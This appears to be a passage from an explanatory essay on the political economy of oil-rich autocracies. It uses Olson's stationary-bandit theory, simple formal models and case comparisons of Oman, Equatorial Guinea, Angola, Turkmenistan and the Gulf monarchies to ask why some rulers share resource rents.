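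Foreign protection has probably reduced the need to share in both Equatorial Guinea and Angola. Moroccan soldiers guarded Obiang for many years after he took power, so he did not have to rely entirely on his own people for protection. During the Cold War, Cuban troops protected the American-run oil installations in Cabinda, so Angola's government kept receiving oil money whether or not local people supported it.

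## How long rulers expect to rule, and whether sharing lasts

The fourth explanation is that a ruler looks after his country if he expects to stay in power for a long time. Schools and roads take years to bring benefits, so a ruler who may soon lose power has little reason to build them.

### Bandits who settle down

The economist Mancur Olson got this idea while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most of them apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he took their money every year and a bandit soon moved on.

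In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) argues that how a ruler treats his subjects depends on what he expects to gain from them later. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry because the next gang will get whatever he leaves, so his victims have no reason to grow more than they can hide. A "stationary bandit" who keeps other thieves out can collect again next year, and a third of a good harvest is worth more to him than all of a bad one. He therefore limits his taxes, protects his subjects and pays for public goods that make them more productive.

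Olson calls this motive an encompassing interest. A ruler who takes a share of what his subjects produce has a stake in their prosperity. Olson therefore dislikes the phrase "predatory state" and sees a settled autocrat as more like a rancher who waters his cattle than a wolf hunting elk.

### How much a selfish ruler spends

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the argument into mathematics. Let G be spending on public goods and Y(G) the output of the whole country, which rises with G. A ruler who takes a share t of output and pays for the public goods himself is left with:

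tY(G) − G

One more dollar of public goods raises output by Y′(G), and the ruler receives t of that. He keeps spending as long as his part of the gain exceeds the dollar he paid, so he stops when:

tY′(G) = 1

A ruler who takes a third of output stops spending when his last dollar raises output by three dollars. The country as a whole would gain from further spending until the last dollar raised output by only one.

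In an invented country where output is 20√G, another unit of public goods adds 10/√G. The ruler's condition then gives G = 100t².

| Ruler's share (t) | Public goods | Output | Ruler keeps | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 20% | 4 | 40 | 4 | 32 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 10 | 0.25 | 9.5 |

In this example, the people are best off under the ruler who taxes them most, because only he gains much from their productivity. The example ignores that taxes discourage work, which limits how far this pattern can go. Azfar and McGuire (2001) include that effect in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* and find that the autocrat raises the tax rate until a further increase would bring in no more money. They note that even the most rapacious dictator will invest in his economy if he controls a lasting government, citing Suharto's Indonesia.

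### When the income comes from a well

An oil rent of R raises the ruler's income to R + tY(G) − G. But R doesn't depend on G, his spending on public goods, so it doesn't change the best choice of G. In the invented country, a ruler with a 50 percent share and an oil rent of 1,000 would still spend 25 on public goods. In strict theory, then, oil neither weakens nor strengthens an encompassing interest, and the ruler keeps the 1,000.

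Oil reduces public goods by lowering the tax rate, t, because a ruler with plenty of rent has little need to tax. If t falls from 50 to 5 percent, public goods fall from 25 to 0.25. If t is zero, public spending brings the ruler no tax revenue. The formula also treats every dollar as equally valuable to the ruler, but one who already receives $5 billion a year may not make much effort to gain another million.

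An oil-rich ruler still has a strong interest in whatever keeps the oil flowing, such as ports, pipelines and guards, but these need few local people. Caselli (2006), in *Power Struggles and the Natural Resource Curse*, points out that a government can exploit its minerals just by issuing a license to a foreign company, whereas industry needs educated workers, roads and courts. The ruler can therefore live well even if his people produce little, unlike Olson's rancher, who depends on his cattle.

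A ruler who owns businesses has a stake in the economy beyond the taxes he collects. Suppose he taxes 5 percent of output and his companies earn a fifth of what is left. He then receives 24 percent of any general increase in output, so he gains from spending another dollar as long as it raises output by more than about $4.20. With taxes alone, it would have to raise output by more than $20. By this logic, a ruling family that owns half the shops might govern better than one that owns none, depending on who the customers are. A company that sells security guards to ExxonMobil or builds conference centers for the state earns nothing extra when farmers become more productive.

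### Why the time horizon matters

A ruler's time horizon is how far ahead he plans, given how long he expects to keep power. Olson observes that a ruler who only cares about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it yields that year. If a factory is worth $10 million and pays $1 million a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last one year takes it, while one who expects to last thirty years leaves it alone and collects the tax. A ruler who expects no future in power has the same incentive to plunder as a roving bandit.

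The same reasoning applies to schools. Suppose a school costs $1 million and raises output by $1 million a year for twenty years, starting in the eleventh year. The table shows the tax a ruler can expect to collect on that extra output, ignoring interest.

| Ruler's share of output | 98% chance of surviving each year | 80% chance of surviving each year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $3.3 million | $0.1 million |
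| 5% | $0.7 million | $0.02 million |

Only the secure ruler with the larger share recovers his $1 million, because doing so takes both a large stake in what people produce and enough time in power to benefit from it.

Olson thinks hereditary succession helps because a king who cares about his heirs plans beyond his own death. He also thinks people had good reason to wish their king a long life. But a ruler's long horizon has its full effect only if his subjects believe he has one. No court can hold an autocrat to a promise not to seize property, so people invest less than they would under secure laws. Olson concludes that good economic performance rarely outlasts one or two dictators.

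### Oil can lengthen or shorten a ruler's horizon

A ruler can use oil money to defend himself, but that money also gives others a reason to replace him. Caselli and Cunningham (2009), in *Leader behaviour and the natural resource curse*, argue that the outcome depends on the ruler's "survival function", which is how his chance of keeping power changes with his resources and choices. They find that some effects of larger rents lead him to invest more in areas such as roads and the rule of law, while others can cause a catastrophic drop in investment.

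Caselli's earlier model shows how both could happen. An ambitious person can either start a business or attempt a coup. Suppose the business would earn him $100 million, a coup has a 20 percent chance of success, and a failed coup would cost him the equivalent of $50 million.

- If the government's oil is worth $500 million, the coup is worth 0.2 × $500 million − 0.8 × $50 million = $60 million, and he goes into business.
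- If the oil is worth $2 billion, the coup is worth $360 million, and he tries to seize power.

The ruler can prevent the coup by developing the economy until business is a better career for the plotter than seizing power. With moderate rents he can afford to do this, and even a selfish ruler invests more than he would without oil. With very large rents, the necessary investment may cost more than keeping power is worth. He then expects a coup, stops investing and takes what he can. The mathematician Alberto Tesei (2016), in *On a model for the nexus between resource wealth and political regimes*, calls this a "fatalistic attitude" and finds that it arises when rents are high, a coup would probably succeed and private business is not profitable enough to keep the plotter from attempting one.

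Caselli had Nigeria in mind. Its oil made control of the government very valuable, and he counts eight successful coups there between 1966 and 1993, although the plotters of 1976 and 1990 never took power. Meanwhile, the share of Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day rose from 36 to 70 percent. Sani Abacha, who ruled from 1993 to 1998, accumulated billions of dollars. Rulers in his position had little reason to build industries that would enrich their successors.

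Nigeria does not represent all oil states, since other studies have found that oil tends to keep autocrats in power longer. Zakharov (2018), in *Resource curse in autocracies*, shows that a ruler who can buy safety may still neglect development. In his model, a ruler divides a budget between the economy and his own security. The ruler values a prosperous country even if he loses office, perhaps for his legacy, but he gets an extra prize for holding office. The figures below follow from Zakharov's illustrative functions, with the prize set at 3.

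| Budget | Spent on development | Spent on security | Chance of keeping power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.37 | 69% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100% |

When the budget rises from 1.0 to 1.5, spending on development falls by almost 90%. The ruler can now buy a good chance of survival, and a prosperous country matters less to him when he expects to keep the benefits of office. Once he is completely safe, every additional dollar goes to development.

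A drop like this is less likely if courts, parties or term limits make each extra year in power harder to secure. Zakharov gives the example of Mexico between the 1940s and 1990s, where the ruling party limited each president to one six-year term.

Zakharov's model lets the ruler spend money only on security and development. A real ruler who is perfectly safe can also spend the surplus on himself, for example on a mansion in Paris. The model leaves out this choice, which separates Qatar from Equatorial Guinea, so the encouraging results in the bottom rows can't be read as a description of Qatar.

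In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes and Political Stability*, Caselli and Andrea Tesei found that autocracies generally became more autocratic after a resource windfall, but deeply entrenched ones hardly changed. This is some evidence that already secure rulers behave differently from others, although the study measured political systems and not who got the money.

### Obiang's long rule

A long horizon and an heir are not enough to make a ruler share wealth widely. President Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979, longer than almost any other leader alive, and his eldest son is vice president, yet he has not done so.

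The table of school investments suggests why he was not. His government relied on oil from foreign-run platforms, so even if he expected to rule for decades, he would have recovered little of what he spent on schools. His family's companies gave the family a wider stake in the economy, but many of them depended on oil companies and government contracts.

He also may never have expected to rule for so long. He came to power by overthrowing a relative, he used foreign guards, and foreign mercenaries tried to remove him in 2004. Cash and property abroad are useful to a ruler who may have to flee, but a ruler who simply enjoys being rich would want them too, so his fortune is not evidence of how long he expected to stay. Researchers can measure how long a ruler lasted but not how long he expected to last.

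Sultan Qaboos of Oman spent far more of his oil money on the public than Obiang did, although on Olson's account he had less reason to care about the distant future. He had no children and never publicly named a successor, leaving his choice in a sealed letter that the family opened after his death in 2020. But he took power at 29 and could expect a long reign, so the comparison counts more against the importance of having an heir than against the importance of expecting to rule for a long time.

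### Two brothers in Abu Dhabi

If circumstances do not fully explain what rulers do, differences between the rulers themselves may explain some of it. Abu Dhabi seems ideal for comparing rulers, because two brothers ruled the same small oil state one after the other.

Sheikh Shakhbut became ruler in 1928, after relatives had killed several of his predecessors. The pearl trade then collapsed, impoverishing the whole coast. After Abu Dhabi began exporting oil in 1962, he distrusted banks, kept money in his palace and put off most of the projects that British officials and merchants proposed. In the 1964/65 school year the emirate had six schools with 528 pupils.

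Shakhbut's younger brother Zayed had governed the inland oasis of Al Ain for two decades and had a reputation for generosity even when he had little to spend. In August 1966 the family agreed that Zayed should replace Shakhbut, and British-led troops helped remove Shakhbut without bloodshed. Zayed immediately started building roads, schools, hospitals and houses, and in 1968 he began a five-year development plan. He also gave money to poorer neighboring sheikhdoms and enlarged the army.

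Shakhbut had ruled for 38 years when his family removed him, so a long reign had not made him generous. It is tempting to conclude that Zayed's character made the difference, and it probably mattered. But three other things had changed:

- **Rents.** Oil income rose severalfold between 1964 and 1967. Shakhbut never had as much to spend as Zayed did, although he held back even what he had.
- **Threats.** Arab nationalism was spreading along the coast, and the Arab League was offering development money to the sheikhdoms, which Britain saw as a way for Egypt to gain influence.
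- **British pressure.** Britain had helped depose the ruler of neighboring Sharjah in 1965, after he welcomed the Arab League. No sheikh could miss the warning.

Zayed's relatives and the British also chose him largely because they expected him to spend. If they had needed a different kind of ruler, they might have picked a different brother. The same problem limits what Oman's change of sultan in 1970 can show about the role of character.

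### Leaders who died in office

A better test would use changes of ruler that happen for reasons unrelated to the economy or politics. Comparing growth before and after a coup is unreliable because coups are less likely when the economy is doing well, as *National Leadership and Economic Growth* explains. A bad economy may bring in a new leader, who can then appear to have caused any later change in growth.

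Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked at leaders who died in office. A heart attack is about as likely in a boom as in a recession. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, according to a Kellogg Insight article about the research, also titled *Do Leaders Matter?* Of these leaders, 65 died in office from natural causes and 12 in accidents. If leaders don't affect growth, it should change no more around those deaths than at other times.

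Jones and Olken found that growth shifted, sometimes up and sometimes down, and that the effect was strongest in autocracies with few limits on the leader's power. An autocrat's character or ideas can therefore matter, at least for growth.

The contrast with democracies is less secure, since it rests on only about 22 deaths of democratic leaders. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings later estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that autocrats were no more likely than democrats to have a statistically significant effect. Many of the leaders who did have one were not the famous ones, so some celebrated dictators may just have ruled when growth was high for other reasons.

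Growth is also a poor measure of sharing. An oil state's economy can grow quickly while its ruler keeps the oil money, as happened in Equatorial Guinea. Nobody seems to have used deaths in office to study how rulers divide resource rents, and there may be too few cases for such a study.

In Turkmenistan, for example, President Niyazov cut pensions and schooling, and his successor reversed the cuts soon after Niyazov's sudden death in 2006. The change of leader was probably the main reason, because the country's institutions had not changed in those few months and gas income had already been rising when Niyazov made the cuts.

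### Why benefits may outlast the threat

A ruler who starts sharing because of a revolt may keep sharing after it ends. Oman's leftist movements had practically disappeared by the late 1970s, but Eibl and Hertog note that its government has continued to provide generous public services since then. They describe welfare as "sticky" because it creates groups with an interest in keeping it, and because taking it away gives the opposition something to organize around.

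The second reason is timing. People who never had a clinic may resent the government in different ways and at different times, but closing every clinic in the country on the first of January would give everyone the same grievance on the same day. Teachers and nurses hired to provide the new services would also lose their salaries, as well as their own access to the services.

A benefit that once reduced the chance of overthrow from 30 to 15 percent may do nothing for a ruler who introduces it after his enemies have gone. But where the benefit already exists, removing it could raise his risk from 2 percent to 10. Under the sharing condition from the previous section, a ruler who would not introduce free health care today may therefore keep it if he inherited it.

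The statistical support is weaker than it looks because Eibl and Hertog's global comparison kept counting a country as threatened even if the movement later collapsed. The 15-year gains they found therefore come from both countries where the danger had passed and countries where it remained.

Oman's rulers never stopped having reasons to worry. When protests broke out in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 jobs. Young people protested over unemployment again in May 2021, soon after the government had introduced a sales tax and begun cutting utility subsidies, and the new sultan, Haitham, ordered officials to create 32,000 jobs. Oil also made the benefits affordable for much of the time since the 1970s, so Oman is an easier test of whether sharing lasts than a government short of money would be.

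### The end of free gas in Turkmenistan

From 1993, households in Turkmenistan received free gas, electricity and water. This cost the government less than it might seem, because the country had far more gas than its pipelines could export. From 2008, drivers also got 120 liters of free petrol a month. By the 2010s, each person's free monthly allowance was 50 cubic meters of gas and 35 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

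The government withdrew these benefits in stages, starting with free petrol in 2014. Russia stopped buying Turkmen gas in 2016, and sales to Iran stopped a year later after a dispute over debts, leaving China as almost the only customer. President Berdimuhamedow abolished the remaining free supplies of gas, electricity and water from the start of 2019.

Turkmenistan ended the policy even though it had lasted a quarter of a century, and no large protests followed. One possible reason is that the new charges were low, so each family lost little. But shortages were severe at the time, and people were queuing for subsidized bread. The more likely reason is that the country had no legal opposition, independent press or unions to turn shared anger into a movement. Eibl and Hertog's second mechanism depends on someone being able to organize people.

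### Angola's diesel and the protests of July 2025

Angola's government had few generous programs to cut, but it had kept fuel extremely cheap. The subsidy cost as much as 4 percent of GDP in a year. The IMF and World Bank had long urged the government to spend the money in ways that better targeted the poor, since people with large cars gained most from cheap fuel.

In June 2023 the price of petrol went from 160 to 300 kwanzas a liter, and five people died in protests in the city of Huambo. The government then raised diesel prices in steps, including from 300 to 400 kwanzas in July 2025. Minibus operators, who carry most of Luanda's commuters, raised their fares and called a three-day strike from July 28. Crowds looted shops, police opened fire and the unrest spread to other provinces. Thirty people died by the official count, including a police officer, and police made more than 1,000 arrests.

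The government did not bring back the old price. It had enough security forces to withstand several days of rioting, and the crowds had no national organization to keep up the pressure. Angola therefore supports half of the argument about sticky benefits. Withdrawing one was dangerous, as the argument predicts, but the government was still able to do it.

The subsidy may have mattered so much because ordinary Angolans received little else from the oil. In 2020 the government had begun Kwenda, a program of cash payments to poor households. But Kwenda concentrated on rural areas, and officials had diverted oil revenue for decades, so a young man in Luanda who paid more for the bus had little reason to believe that the savings would come back to him.

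### New taxes and fewer subsidies in the Gulf

Gulf rulers have been taking benefits away too, mostly since oil prices fell in 2014, and they have done it with much less violence.

| Benefit | What governments did |
|---|---|
| Freedom from sales tax | Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in 2018, Bahrain in 2019 and Oman in 2021. Saudi Arabia tripled its rate to 15 percent in 2020, and Bahrain doubled its rate to 10 percent in 2022. |
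| Cheap petrol | The UAE linked prices to world markets in 2015, and Qatar followed in 2016. |
| Freedom from income tax | Oman passed an income tax law in 2025. |
| Public employees' allowances | Saudi Arabia cut them in September 2016 and restored them in April 2017. |
| Free schools and clinics | All six monarchies kept them for citizens. |

Oman's personal income tax is the first in the Gulf monarchies. It will take 5 percent of income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000) a year, and the government expected it to affect about 1 percent of the population. It starts in 2028, so those who will pay it have had years of warning. The government also replaced some of what it took away. Since 2024 it has paid 10 rials a month for every Omani child and 115 rials a month to every citizen over 60. These payments cost less than subsidizing electricity for everyone and do more for poor families.

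The Saudi allowances show how quickly a ruler can reverse a cut. About two-thirds of working Saudis had government jobs, and the cuts lowered pay for many of them at once. Activists called for demonstrations on a weekend in April 2017, and King Salman restored the allowances that same weekend. Officials credited better public finances, and oil prices had recovered somewhat, so the threatened protests may not have been the only reason. Three years later, when the pandemic had emptied the streets and oil prices had crashed, the government stopped a separate cost-of-living allowance and tripled the sales tax, and it did not reverse either decision.

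These taxes also give rulers a slightly larger stake in their citizens' prosperity. With a 15 percent sales tax, the Saudi treasury gains when citizens can afford to buy more. Its share is still small. By the rule tY′(G) = 1, a purely selfish king with no other stake would stop spending once another dollar raised sales by less than about $7.

### Which benefits survived

The Gulf benefits that survived best were services that citizens use every week and salaries they already received. Governments found it easier to raise prices and introduce taxes, because they could do so in small steps and partly offset the increases with cash for poorer households. They also saved money on people who had not yet received benefits. For example, a graduate who waits three years for a ministry job loses a great deal, even though the government has not cut an existing salary.

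Gengler and colleagues studied Qataris' preferences and found that benefits open to every citizen matter more than private patronage for upholding the bargain between ruler and citizens. This fits with Gulf governments mostly protecting free schools and clinics, but less well with several of them raising the price of electricity, since cheap electricity was also open to every citizen.

The kind of benefit cannot be the whole explanation, because Niyazov could afford the health care, schooling and pensions that Gulf rulers have protected, but cut them anyway. He had no reason to fear the people who lost out. Saudi state employees were a greater threat because they were numerous, lived close together in cities and had lost pay on the same day, and because crowds had overthrown neighboring governments in 2011. Their king could also afford to give in, since he had hundreds of billions of dollars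 in reserves. Angola's minibus passengers were angry enough to riot, but their government was deep in debt and could not easily have bought them off.

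## Comparisons that separate the explanations

Kuwait has enormous rents per citizen, a hereditary ruler and a history of mass protest, so its free hospitals are evidence for three of the four explanations. Countries where the explanations predict different outcomes are more useful for telling them apart. Equatorial Guinea had the money to share but no mass movement, Angola had a powerful rebel movement but much less money, and Saudi Arabia has far more citizens than its generous neighbors.

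### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per head a year in resource rents. Eibl and Hertog report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109.

These figures measure different things. Infant mortality counts deaths before the first birthday, while under-five mortality also counts deaths in the next four years, so it is always higher. The labels also seem to be swapped. The Omani numbers are close to the infant rates in the World Bank's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman*, and the 2010 number for Equatorial Guinea matches the under-five rate in UNICEF's country profile *Equatorial Guinea*. Comparable figures are available in the World Bank's *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea* and UNICEF's *Oman*.

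| Deaths per 1,000 births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Infant, 2010 | 9.5 | 75.1 |
| Infant, 2023 | 8.4 | 49.1 |
| Under five, 1990 | 39.4 | 176.7 |
| Under five, 2010 | 11.7 | 109.4 |
| Under five, 2024 | 10.3 | 68.0 |

In 2010 a child in Equatorial Guinea was about nine times as likely as an Omani child to die before the age of five. Comparing one country's under-five rate with the other's infant rate gives a misleading figure of twelve times. The rate of 69 given earlier for Equatorial Guinea in 2012 is almost certainly the infant rate, since under-five mortality that year was 102.

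A bigger problem is that Oman began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's first large field started producing in 1996. An average for 1995 to 2014 leaves out the previous quarter of a century, when Oman was already building clinics with its oil income.

A fairer comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea starts when each had the same death rate. IndexMundi's *Oman*, which reproduces World Bank data, puts the country's under-five mortality at 168 in 1975, soon after oil prices soared. Equatorial Guinea's rate was also 168 in 1996, the year its boom began.

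| Under-five deaths per 1,000 births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 168 (1975) | 168 (1996) |
| 14 years later | 43 (1989) | 109 (2010) |
| 28 years later | 14 (2003) | 68 (2024) |

The late start therefore explains only part of the gap. Equatorial Guinea could also use vaccines and treatments that were cheaper or better than those available to Oman in the 1970s. Providing services in Oman was not easy either, since its people were spread thinly across a mountainous country.

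Disease could explain some of the rest, because malaria is much more common in Equatorial Guinea than in Oman. But climate does not stop a government from vaccinating children. In UNICEF's latest figures, 99 percent of Omani children receive a second dose of measles vaccine, compared with 53 percent in Equatorial Guinea.

Qaboos was not responsible for all of Oman's progress. Under-five mortality fell by 38 percent in the 1960s, when his father was building almost nothing, then by 52 percent in the 1970s and 65 percent in the 1980s. The estimates for the 1960s are rough, but they suggest that Qaboos' spending sped up a decline that had already begun.

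Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar rent per head, so rent cannot explain why Oman's ruler shared and Equatorial Guinea's did not. (Oman's rent per citizen was somewhat higher than its rent per head, because many of its residents are foreigners.) Both rulers lasted for decades, and Equatorial Guinea's shared less even though he had a son to succeed him. Both also depended on small circles of supporters. The threat of revolt does distinguish them, since Oman had a leftist rebellion and Equatorial Guinea had no mass movement.

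This comparison supports the theory less than it seems to, because the theory was based on Oman and so was bound to fit it. The two countries also differ in region, colonial history and foreign advisers, and a single pair of countries cannot show which difference mattered.

### Why UNITA did not bring welfare to Angola

UNITA tried to take over Angola's central government from 1975 until 2002. If the simplest version of the threat explanation were right, the ruling MPLA would have responded by spending heavily on clinics and schools. But infant mortality barely changed for much of the war. The World Bank's *Infant Mortality Rate for Angola* gives 125 deaths per 1,000 births in 1980 and 120 in 1994.

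The war began when a power-sharing agreement between Portugal and three independence movements collapsed. As Fernandes Wanda recounts, armies from Zaire and South Africa invaded just before independence to support the MPLA's rivals. The government therefore faced a threat at least as serious as the one in Oman, and there are several possible reasons why it responded differently.

Angola had too little oil money to copy Oman, but it could have done more than it did. In 1998 it pumped about 730,000 barrels a day and oil sold for around $12, so its output was worth little more than $200 per person before costs, and the government had an army to pay. Human Rights Watch calculated that over $4 billion in oil revenue disappeared between 1997 and 2002. That was roughly $40 per Angolan per year, far more than childhood vaccination would have cost.

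One explanation for Angola's poor services is that the war destroyed them. Fighting closed roads, emptied villages and left mines in the fields, so even a generous government would have struggled to run rural clinics. UNICEF's *Angola* shows under-five mortality falling from 166 per 1,000 live births in 2002, when the war ended, to 83 in 2010. The fall supports this explanation, but the war does not account for poor services in Luanda, which the government held throughout.

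**UNITA's politics and supporters.** Eibl and Hertog found clear welfare gains only after leftist movements. UNITA had Maoist origins, but South Africa and the United States helped it fight a Marxist government for most of the war, so a welfare state was not its main demand. *Angola in the international arena* (2024) describes an MPLA that relied on city dwellers, while much of the rural population supported UNITA and other opposition parties. To win over those rural supporters, the government would have had to build clinics in areas it did not control.

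Most of Angola's oil lay offshore, near the coast that the MPLA held, while UNITA paid for its war with diamonds from the interior, according to E-International Relations' *The Angolan Civil War*. The MPLA government could therefore lose most of the countryside and still receive its oil income. When UNITA seized the onshore oil town of Soyo in 1993, the government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African military company, to help retake it.

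Cammett and colleagues invoke a "proportionality principle", under which rulers give people benefits in proportion to the violence those people could cause. UNITA could cause a lot of violence, and its politicians received ministries in a unity government in 1997. But these posts were private benefits for leaders, and the war resumed the next year.

The shortage of money seems the most important of these reasons, because it also explains what happened later. While UNITA was dangerous, Angola had little oil income per person. By 2009 its oil exports were worth about $1,900 per person, but UNITA's army had been gone for seven years, so the government never had both a strong reason to share and plenty of money to share. Its decision to let so much wartime revenue disappear still counts against the idea that fear reliably makes rulers share what they have.

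Angola's classification in Eibl and Hertog's global data depends on how strictly their definitions are applied. Its oil income in 1998 was below their threshold of $500 per person, so strictly it would count as oil-poor, and they do not expect threats to bring consistent improvement in oil-poor countries. When the threat began is also debatable, because armed movements had fought the Portuguese since 1961. Angola could therefore be a hard case for the theory without affecting their main statistical result.

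Angola's recovery also complicates the use of child mortality to measure sharing, because peace can save many children even where the government provides little. Angola's under-five mortality rate has been lower than Equatorial Guinea's since 2005, despite much lower rent per head. But only 52 percent of Angolan children receive the full course of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, compared with 78 percent in Equatorial Guinea, and 48 percent are stunted, compared with 17 percent.

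### Twenty million Saudi citizens

Saudi Arabia is a test of whether generosity requires a small population. About two-thirds of its residents were citizens in 2014, which puts rent per citizen at roughly $18,000, close to the $16,500 estimated for Equatorial Guinea. The Saudi government still shared widely, even with around 20 million citizens.

A large population therefore does not prevent sharing if the rent is large enough. The Saudi and Equatoguinean governments had similar rent per citizen but treated their people very differently, so rent per citizen did not determine policy by itself.

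Saudi rulers began to share more widely when they felt threatened. Egypt's President Nasser drew enormous crowds when he visited Riyadh in the 1950s. In 1962 British diplomats reported that ordinary Saudis liked Egyptian radio attacks on King Saud because the attacks made him think harder about development. Saud and his brother, Crown Prince Faisal, were competing for power, and each tried to promise more welfare than the other.

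In his program of November 1962, Faisal promised better schools, health care and political reform. He carried out the welfare promises but not the political reform, and he cut the royal family's allowances. This does not fit selectorate theory well, because the theory predicts that a ruler with a small coalition will protect the payments to its members. Saudi princes had the power to depose a king, but they may have accepted smaller allowances because they would have lost everything in a revolution.

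The threats of a coup and a mass revolt are also hard to separate in the Saudi case. In 1969 the government discovered a plot by nationalist officers, and the next year it began its first five-year development plan. Nationalist officers in Egypt and Iraq had enjoyed popular support, so the king could hope that better living standards would make a similar coup less popular.

A long personal time horizon cannot explain the large spending package that King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced during the Arab uprisings of 2011. He was in his mid-eighties, and although he may have cared about his family's future, he had little reason to expect many more years on the throne.

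### Seven countries and four explanations

In their simplest versions, the explanations predict wide sharing where rent per citizen is high, the winning coalition is broad, a mass movement threatens to take over the central government, or the ruler has a long time horizon. The table shows how well each prediction fits. *Anatomy of an oil-based welfare state* (El-Katiri, Fattouh and Segal, 2011) supports the last column's judgment on Kuwait, describing a relatively egalitarian economy in which the state provides citizens with essential services.

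| Country | Rent per citizen | Coalition | Mass threat | Time horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | Very high: **fits** | Ruling family and merchants: **fails** | Nationalists in the 1950s: **fits** | Long, hereditary: **fits** | Broad sharing |
| Qatar | Very high: **fits** | Ruling family: **fails** | Protests in 1963: **fits** | Hereditary, but relatives deposed rulers: **unclear** | Broad sharing, after a slow start |
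| Oman | Middling: **unclear** | Sultan's circle and British backers: **fails** | Leftist rebellion: **fits** | Long, but no son: **fits** | Broad sharing from 1970 |
| Saudi Arabia | Middling: **unclear** | Large royal family: **fails** | Nationalists in the 1950s and 1960s: **fits** | Long for the family: **fits** | Broad sharing |
| Equatorial Guinea | Middling: **fails** | President's clan: **fits** | None: **fits** | Long in practice: **fails** | Plunder |
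| Turkmenistan | Low, but poorly measured: **unclear** | President's circle: **fits** | None: **fits** | Niyazov was president for life: **fails** | Plunder, with cheap utilities |
| Angola | Low: **fits in part** | Party leaders and generals: **fits** | UNITA until 2002: **fails** | 38 years under dos Santos: **fails** | Plunder |

The mass threat explanation does best, failing in one of the seven cases. Coalition size and time horizon do worse because they hardly vary across the cases, so they cannot account for a large difference in outcomes. All seven regimes had small coalitions by the usual measures, and nearly all had rulers or families who held power for decades. Those two explanations could still work in a more detailed form, for example if it matters who belongs to the coalition or how long the ruler expected to last.

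Every row of the table is consistent with the explanation that autocrats share widely when they have resource money and face a mass threat at the same time. The four generous countries had both. Equatorial Guinea had the money but no mass threat, Angola had the two at different times, and Turkmenistan had no mass movement.

But a pattern like this is easy to find in seven countries once the outcomes are known. All four generous countries are Arab monarchies with close historical ties to one another, so being an Arab monarchy would also fit all seven cases. Libya under Gaddafi is some evidence against that explanation, since it provided similar benefits but was not a monarchy.

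### How a control for income can reverse a result

Studies of many countries should be more reliable than a table of seven, but their findings conflict on whether resource rents help or harm. Eibl and Hertog list studies that link rents to lower spending on health and education, fewer pupils in secondary school, more deaths among young children and faster spread of HIV. Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui and, separately, José Pineda and Francisco Rodríguez found that resources improved human development.

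Much of the disagreement comes from holding income per person constant, a practice Michael Herb and Jack Paine have criticized. A hypothetical example shows how this can make a benefit look like a harm.

Suppose that secondary school enrollment, E, depends on income from work, W, and oil rent, R, both in thousands of dollars per head:

E = 20 + 5W + 2R

In this comparison, each extra $1,000 of oil rent raises enrollment by 2 percentage points. Income from work raises it more, perhaps because the ruler keeps some of the oil rent.

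| Country | Income from work | Oil rent | Total income per head | Enrollment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil country | $2,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | 46% |
| The same country without oil | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 | 30% |
| Industrial country | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | 70% |

Oil raised enrollment by 16 points, from 30 to 46 percent. But a study that holds total income constant compares the oil country with the industrial one and finds enrollment 24 points lower. The algebra gives the same result. Total income is Y = W + R, so W = Y − R, and substituting this into the formula gives:

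E = 20 + 5Y − 3R

The estimated effect of oil is now −3 instead of +2. The estimate is negative whenever a dollar of oil rent raises schooling less than a dollar earned through work, even if both raise it.

A negative result of this kind suggests that governments turn oil money into schooling less effectively than other countries turn ordinary income into schooling, perhaps because rulers steal or waste the oil money. It does not show that people would have been better off if the oil had stayed in the ground.

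Controlling only for conditions before the oil, as Cotet and Tsui did, also captures the indirect damage oil does. If an oil boom raised wages and drove local factories out of business, income from work might fall from $2,000 to $1,500. Enrollment would then be 43.5 percent, and the total benefit of oil would be 13.5 points instead of 16. Holding current income from work constant would leave out that loss.

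No choice of controls solves every problem. Companies may explore more in stable countries, which would probably have had better schools anyway. The positive average also seems to come entirely from high-rent countries in the Middle East and North Africa, so it may reflect how the Gulf monarchies used their oil more than oil's usual effect.

Eibl and Hertog controlled for income per head in their main analysis, although they had criticized others for doing so. They were estimating the effect of a threat rather than the effect of oil, but a threat could also change income. Their main findings held when they repeated the analysis without income or similar controls.

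### When neighbors copy one another

Even the larger studies have few relevant cases. For the year a serious movement appeared, Eibl and Hertog had secondary enrollment data for 52 countries and primary enrollment data for only 34. One of the smallest groups in their analysis had four countries.

Gulf rulers also watched each other closely. In 1967 the ruler of Dubai approvingly quoted King Faisal's saying that revolution comes from poverty. If one ruler tried welfare and three others copied him, the four countries would be little more evidence than one. The rulers might all have been right about the danger, but they might also have been following a regional fashion.

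To check for copying, Eibl and Hertog repeated their analysis using only the first country in each region to face each type of movement. The main results were similar, so copying is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though this test had even fewer cases.

### Institutions older than the oil

A rival explanation is that conditions before oil determined how widely rulers would share the money. Cammett and colleagues describe research that attributes the Gulf's relative success to inclusive bargains between rulers and leading families, lighter colonial rule and the way its monarchies developed. On this view, oil added money to arrangements that already existed.

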